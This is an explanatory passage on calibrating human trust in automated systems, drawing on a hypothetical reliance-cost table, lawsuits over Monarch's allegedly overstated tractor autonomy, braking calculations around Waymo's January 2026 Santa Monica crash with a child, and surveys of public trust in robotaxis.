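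Larwood and colleagues use an imaginary air traffic control system to show how a poor explanation can cause opposite errors. A controller who cannot understand the system's recommendation in time may follow it anyway or start ignoring the system altogether. To detect such habits, Larwood and colleagues propose monitoring which recommendations operators accept and looking for unusual patterns.

A machine could use those patterns, or a driver's gaze, to estimate trust and adapt to it. Suppose *T*(*m*) is the trust a person would have after message *m*, and *R* is the machine's reliability in the current situation, on the same scale. The machine should choose the message that makes |*T*(*m*) − *R*| smallest. If it chose the message with the largest *T*(*m*), it would be persuading people to trust it whether or not it was reliable. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* models how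 trust changes after different messages, which is a first step towards estimating *T*(*m*). Estimates based on gaze will sometimes be wrong, because drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study stopped monitoring before their trust had recovered.

### Do explanations improve judgement?

Some evidence suggests that explanations can make people more trusting without helping them recognise when the machine will fail. *Information vs situation* describes a virtual reality study in which people who had seen a more informative display were more willing to try a real autonomous vehicle. Their willingness doesn't show that they could tell a good car from a bad one. Kaufman and Kirsh similarly found that explanations changed people's opinion of the driving even though the driving was the same.

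To test the objection, researchers need to include trips on which the machine fails and record whether people rely on it less on those trips. For example, out of 100 trips, 90 might go well and 10 might end in failure unless the person took over. As in the earlier stopping rule, a needless takeover could carry a penalty of 1 and a missed failure a penalty of 30.

| Explanation | Good trips left alone | Failing trips left alone | Total trips left alone | Cost |
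|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 57 | 126 |
| Persuasive | 72 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 77 | 168 |
| Informative | 72 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 73 | 48 |

An experiment that measured only average reliance would rank the persuasive explanation first, although it leads to the worst outcomes of the three. The informative explanation increases reliance nearly as much, but on the right trips. The objection therefore applies to studies that measure only trust, comfort or willingness to ride, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless. An engineer can use this kind of test to find out whether an explanation helps before adding it to a vehicle.

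### Monarch and the driverless tractor

Farmers have to decide how far to trust a machine before they have used it for a season, so they depend on what the seller tells them. The Californian company Monarch Tractor promoted its electric tractor, the MK-V, as capable of driving itself. According to Pleasanton Weekly, Burks Tractor, an Idaho dealer, bought ten for more than $750,000 and sued Monarch in October 2025. Burks alleged that Monarch's sales team tried several times to make the tractors work autonomously, then admitted that they had limited autonomy and could not operate autonomously indoors. Farm Equipment reports that Burks says Monarch had described the tractors as "fully autonomous and not limited by location or time".

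Two dealers in Washington State filed similar suits in December. One alleged that the tractors still could not operate autonomously as promised, more than two years after it had signed its dealer agreement. The wiki article *Monarch Tractor* reports that the company denied the allegations through its lawyers, who asked in January 2026 to withdraw from the case because Monarch would no longer direct its defence or pay them.

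A vineyard owner interviewed by Farm Equipment liked the idea of using the tractor to control weeds without chemicals, but described its hydraulics as finicky and its self-driving mode as dangerous. The tractor hit vines, and someone always had to ride on it, even though the owner had expected a driverless machine.

Monarch warned 102 employees of layoffs in a letter dated 19 November 2025 and told them it would switch to licensing its software. Precision Farming Dealer reports that Monarch laid off nearly everyone that autumn and left its headquarters early in 2026, before it closed. The company had another problem besides the dispute over autonomy, because its manufacturer, Foxconn, had sold the factory in August 2025, which ended production of the tractor.

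The failure also raised the question of who pays when a machine does not work as sold. Farm Equipment reports that the failure left dealers worried about unsold stock and about whether a new manufacturer could meet its obligation to buy tractors back. In the same magazine's coverage of the closure, Jon Rossi of the company Digital Iron argues that the winners in farm technology will be those who solve service, uptime and integration with dealers, rather than those with the best AI. Farmers are unlikely to have the skills to repair a navigation system themselves, so they have good reason not to rely on one that their dealer cannot repair either.

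"Autonomous" is too vague a word for a sales contract. A farmer could instead ask for a maximum number of interventions per hour in a named vineyard, with a trial there and a refund if the tractor exceeds that maximum. The HCA Lab's scale, based on the time between interventions, would suit this purpose. Such a contract would give the farmer accurate expectations from the start and make disputes easier to settle.

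### The Santa Monica crash

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi that had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The taxi, travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, braked but still hit her. She had minor injuries.

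According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimated from its own model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, and said the difference demonstrated the safety benefit of its technology.

A short calculation shows what this comparison can settle. If a car brakes steadily at rate *a* over a distance *d*, its speed at impact is given by:

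*v*_impact² = *v*² − 2*ad*

If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², a car that hits at 6 mph has braked for about 3.6 m, and one that hits at 14 mph has braked for about 1.3 m. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2.3 m difference in 0.3 seconds, which is the difference in reaction time. If Waymo's model is right, the faster reaction helped the girl a great deal, because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph.

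The comparison doesn't show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. The same formula gives a rough answer for slower cars, assuming the girl appears at the same distance and each driver reacts as quickly as before.

| Driver | Speed when she appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Waymo's modelled human | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Waymo's modelled human | 15 mph | About 10 mph |
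| Waymo car | 15 mph | Stops in time |
| Waymo's modelled human | 12 mph | Stops just in time |

Slowing by 2 mph would have let the Waymo car stop, and a human who slowed by 5 mph could have stopped despite reacting later. According to the NTSB, the crash happened only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* makes this objection without the arithmetic. Waymo's model covers how a driver reacts once a child is visible, but a careful driver near a school at drop-off time would have been more cautious beforehand. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) cites Koopman's comparison with young drivers, who have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records.

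Waymo's own researchers make the same distinction between avoiding a conflict and responding to one that has begun. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) study only the response. They simulated 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions, and a model of an attentive human driver prevented 10. The software also reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver is always as attentive as their model. The model is therefore a demanding standard for reactions, but not for choosing a safe speed.

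The company also chooses how demanding the standard is. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that engineers can change the model's response time, which is like picking a faster or slower part of the human population. Since 0.3 seconds makes the difference between 6 and 14 mph here, outsiders need to know which setting Waymo used and how much other settings would change the result.

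Waymo (2026) has since introduced a newer model of a careful driver, ReD, that can also represent slowing down before a danger appears. The company has released research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can examine it. Schumann, Engström and colleagues present the model in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026), and four of the seven researchers work for Waymo. An earlier version, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), discloses that the company also paid for part of the research at Delft University of Technology. Someone independent of Waymo should therefore run the model on the company's crashes, although these ties don't make it wrong.

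The NTSB is well placed to do so because it has video from the school and the car. It could test a range of response times and approach speeds and publish the results with the settings. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into the broader question of whether the car was cautious enough, given the time of day and the children nearby. In Axios, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, called on Waymo to share the video, which would let the public see what the girl was doing before she emerged.

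Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that critics called for Waymo's suspension after the crash, while some local advocates defended the company. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* says the crash was the second recorded case of a Waymo car making contact with a child.

### What the polls found

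Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that in a February survey of 5,119 American adults, a month after the crash, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Among people who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

Riding in a driverless car may well make people more comfortable with them, but people who are already comfortable are also more likely to try one. The research company Cox Automotive came closer to measuring the effect of riding in its October survey by asking riders whether their views had changed. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% of riders said the experience had improved their view. This result still relies on memory and leaves out anyone who refused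 to ride. Among people who had never ridden, 64% wanted the cars to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, while 27% of respondents worried that the cars might be too cautious.

The surveys disagree on how many people have ridden in a self-driving vehicle. Pew found 5%, and Batur and Pendyala of Arizona State University found about 7% in a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* gives Cox's figure as 18%. Robotaxi services grew between spring and October, but hardly enough to explain the difference. The surveys probably reached different kinds of people or asked the question differently, so trends within one survey are more informative than comparisons between surveys.

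Trends in trust also need careful interpretation. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share of drivers in AAA's annual survey who would trust a self-driving vehicle rose from 9% to 13% in a year. But Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that comfort with robotaxis had declined over a longer period. The most common concern was a malfunction.

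Opinion also varies between cities that have the service. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* describes a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, in which 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing and 18% viewed them negatively. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* reports an advocacy group's survey in which 36% of respondents in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered autonomous vehicles safe. The questions differ, and an advocacy group may word its questions to suit its case, so the gap between San Francisco and the Texas cities could be smaller than it looks.

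None of these polls can show whether the public's trust is accurate, because they ask about driverless cars in general. The insurance researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, which suggests that many people trust them too little on ordinary streets. The same people might trust them too much around school buses or closed freeway lanes. A better poll would ask about each situation separately, so that people could compare the answers with the failure rate in each. The public needs records of failures to make that comparison, and between 80% and 83% of respondents in the three Texan cities wanted companies to report every collision to the government.
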